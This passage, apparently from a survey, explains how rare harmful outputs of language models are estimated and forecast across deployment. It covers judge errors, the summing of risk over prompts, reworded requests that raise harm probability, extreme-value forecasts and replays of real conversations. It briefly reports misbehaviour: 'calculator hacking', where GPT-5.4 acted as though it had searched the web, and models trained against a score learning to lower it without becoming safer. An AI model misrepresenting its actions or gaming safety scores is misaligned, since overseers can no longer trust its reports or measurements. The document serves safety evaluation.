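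Subtracting the false-positive rate is not practical, because getting the real rate within 10% would require knowing the false-positive rate to within 0.1%. That takes about a million false alarms, from ten billion harmless outputs. Reviewing the flagged outputs by hand works better. If a sampler produces them in the right proportions, about 10,000 independent ones contain 100 real cases, enough for a relative error of 10%. If the outputs have unequal weights, the developer should sample them for review with probabilities proportional to those weights. The reviewers must also be very reliable, because wrongly confirming even 1% of the false alarms would double the estimate.

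Reviewing flagged outputs can't reveal harm that the judge missed. If the judge misses half the real cases, the estimate will be half what it should be, and finding the missing half means searching through millions of unflagged outputs.

Nazeri and colleagues' examples show how crude a word list can be. Several flagged answers open with a warning that the activity is illegal and then name a general-purpose networking package. One recipe lists the explosive itself, under another name, as its first ingredient. The tree search adds the full probability of such answers to the bound, although it is debatable whether they are harmful.

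A sampler that favours high scores makes the problem worse. Suppose the judge scores real harmful answers 0.8 and some garbled text 1.0. A tilt of λ = 50 multiplies the odds in favour of the garbled text by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even if the tested model produces this text 1,000 times less often than real harm, it will outnumber real harm in the tilted sample by 22 to 1. The importance weights correct the proportions on average, but most of the samples are still the judge's mistakes. Capping the score at the threshold for harm removes the garbled text's advantage. However, 99% of the flagged outputs in the earlier example would still be false alarms, because the judge's score defines the event being estimated.

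A second judge can remove many false positives if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each wrongly flag one harmless output in 10,000, independently, would both flag only one in 100 million. But judges built from similar models and training data probably share some mistakes, and a sampler that targets outputs both judges flag will concentrate on those shared mistakes.

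## What does the estimate for one prompt say about deployment?

The estimate gives the probability of a harmful output for one prompt, but a deployed model answers millions of different prompts. The expected number of harmful outputs is the sum of the probabilities for all of them. A few unusual prompts can account for most of that sum, and a test set may contain none of them.

### Adding up the risk

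Suppose n queries arrive, and query i has harm probability pᵢ. The expected number of harmful outputs is the sum of the pᵢ. If the model draws its answers independently, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is close to 1 − exp(−sum of the pᵢ) when every pᵢ is small. The two quantities nearly agree only while the sum is well below 1. When the sum is 1, the chance of at least one harmful output is only 63%.

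The table shows a made-up day with a million queries of three kinds.

| Queries a day | Harm probability of each | Expected harmful outputs | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 1% |
| 9,990 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 9% |
| 10 | 10⁻² | 0.100 | 90% |

The expected number of harmful outputs totals 0.111 a day, so the chance of at least one is about 10% on a single day and 96% over a month. Ten queries in a million account for nearly all of the expected number.

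A developer who measures 1,000 random queries has a 99% chance of drawing none of those ten. The estimated total is then about 0.011 harmful outputs a day, ten times too low. In the other 1% of cases, it is about 10 a day, 90 times too high. This is the same coverage failure as in the missed-mode example, but with prompts instead of outputs. Better estimates for each prompt don't fix it. Even with exact harm probabilities, the developer would need about 8 million random queries to estimate the total with a relative error of 10%. If they instead sampled one answer per query and counted the harmful ones, they would need about 900 million queries.

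### Rewording a request

Two queries that ask for the same thing can have very different harm probabilities. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around safety training. They then estimated the harm probability of every version by importance sampling. The table shows two of the requests, each with its most harmful rewrite.

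| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |

Ordinary sampling confirmed that the effect is real, although picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates it. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers each to the original and to the rewrite with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. Phi-4 did so for 5% of the originals and 31% of the rewrites.

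An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the request. Suppose users are equally likely to send each of the 26 versions of the first request to Llama-3.1-8B. The worst rewrite alone then makes the average probability of a harmful output at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, almost 400 times the probability for the original wording.

### Predicting new queries from old ones

Angell and colleagues next used their estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. Let F(τ) be the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ. If n new queries come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

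1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, estimated F from 30% of them, and predicted the worst case for the other 70%. They call the approximation reliable and plot the match but give no numerical error. They present this as an application of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, but their prediction uses only the observed shares and not the theory's limiting laws. They also mention predicting average harm but test only the worst-case prediction.

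The test is easier than deployment would be. Each request has 25 rewrites and the split is random, so practically every request has versions on both sides of the split, and the result applies to new wordings of familiar requests. The harm probabilities on both sides also come from the same kind of importance sampling, so the test would not reveal an error common to all of them.

The observed shares also can't predict anything worse than the worst query in the test set. If exactly one of the about 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, the predicted chance that at least one of the 5,400 new queries does so is about 90%. If that query had fallen on the other side of the split, the prediction would have been zero.

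### Extrapolating from the highest scores

To go beyond the test set, one has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues start from the harm probability of each query, which they call its *elicitation probability*, and forecast three quantities for n queries at deployment:

- the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest elicitation probability among them;
- the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold;
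- the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory allows three limiting shapes for the distribution of the maximum of many random scores, and they assume the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ approaches a straight line in ψ at high scores. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

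On this line, each tenfold step towards rarer queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. That step multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

Most of the tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. That probability leaves out all other responses that give the same information. They compared the forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

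| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a factor of 50. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, so for the average error to be 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

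A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked whether they contained a key term. The average error in the worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, 100 answers can't give a non-zero estimate below 1%, so this result applies to queries that are already fairly dangerous.

### When the tail bends

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their test sets. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine what goes wrong even without a change of distribution. They split the forecast error into three parts:

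- noise from the small number of top scores, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line uses ten of them;
- curvature of the true tail, which can push the forecast either way;
- rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the test set, which make the forecast too low.

The noise may help explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts for dangerous substances were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum instead used real toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. Their forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

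The ten dangerous queries in the made-up day are one such missing kind. A line through the other queries' scores has no information about them, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster could do better from common prompts alone if those prompts reveal little about the rare ones. They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst scores follow the line. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. But it also produces a different model from the one the developer started with, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a score can learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

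### Artificial prompts

Searching for dangerous prompts requires knowing how common each prompt is, but nobody has a formula for this for the prompts that users will write. Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by using simple random prompts. RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), constructs an artificial distribution of prompts. It draws 200 numbers from a bell curve, converts them into 40 points in the space where a small *surrogate* model represents tokens, and replaces each point with the nearest token. Subset simulation then changes the 200 numbers to find prompts with more extreme responses. The method uses only the tested model's answers, so it works through an ordinary interface.

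The researchers tested for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for extremely repetitive answers. These behaviours waste computing resources but are not harmful content. Ten open-weight models were tested for both, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong answers only.

RareTrap needed as few as 200 evaluations only when the behaviour occurred on at least a tenth of prompts. In those cases it stopped after the first batch, which is direct counting. Rarer behaviours took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. The lowest estimate was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lower limit of 6,000 tokens. The average estimates agreed with direct counting in four comparisons, and the researchers claim accuracy only within the range those comparisons cover.

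The estimates depended heavily on the surrogate. With the tested model as its own surrogate, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote overlong answers to 55% of prompts. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the figure was 0.9%, about 59 times lower. Both figures can be correct because the two surrogates define different prompt distributions, so the figures measure different quantities. The researchers warn that their results are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment. Models can still be compared if they share a surrogate. With Qwen3-0.6B, the probability of an overlong answer ranged from about 0.1% to 100% across the ten open-weight models.

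### Replaying real conversations

A developer whose model is already in use can take prompts from its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement, which a grader model labels. Since the conversations are a random sample of real use and each gets one answer, the share of bad answers estimates the average harm probability without an estimate for any single prompt.

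OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts how often four releases in the GPT-5 series would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

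The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the live system, not from changes in what users asked. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, most of the error remained. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better mainly on behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

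The method counts failures directly, so it can't measure the rates of very rare ones. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and reweighting the results, which is importance sampling over prompts. They add that even this would miss failures that arise only when people use a new model in ways that don't appear in the old conversations.

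### How errors in single estimates carry over

Independent errors partly cancel when the estimates are added up. If the estimates for the ten dangerous queries in the made-up day each have a relative error of 50%, the daily total has an error of 14%. Testing more prompts doesn't reduce an error that all the estimates share. If an altered model misses nine tenths of the harm on every prompt, for example, the total will be ten times too low. The error-prone judge from the previous section would add 100 false alarms a day to a true total of 0.111 cases.

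The highest of many estimates is usually too high. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a harm probability of 10⁻⁴, and a developer samples 10,000 answers to each. The average count is one harmful answer, but the highest count will probably be five or six, so the prompt with that count looks five or six times as dangerous as it is. Sampling new answers to that prompt would correct the estimate.

Extrapolation can magnify an error. In the straight-line example, suppose the estimate for the one-in-1,000 query is 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, while the estimate for the one-in-100 query is still correct. The exponent now shrinks to five sixths of its previous value at each step, and the forecast for one query in 100,000 falls from 1.7% to 0.03%, so a tenfold error in one estimate makes the forecast about 50 times too low. If both estimates are ten times too low, the forecast is only about six times too low.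 The forecast error is greatest when the estimation error differs between the most dangerous queries and the rest, as it may if an altered model suits some kinds of request better than others.

Estimates of zero are also a problem, because their score is minus infinity and the line can't include them. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per query, and raised this to 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. They suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates in the same forecast, but neither paper tests the combination.
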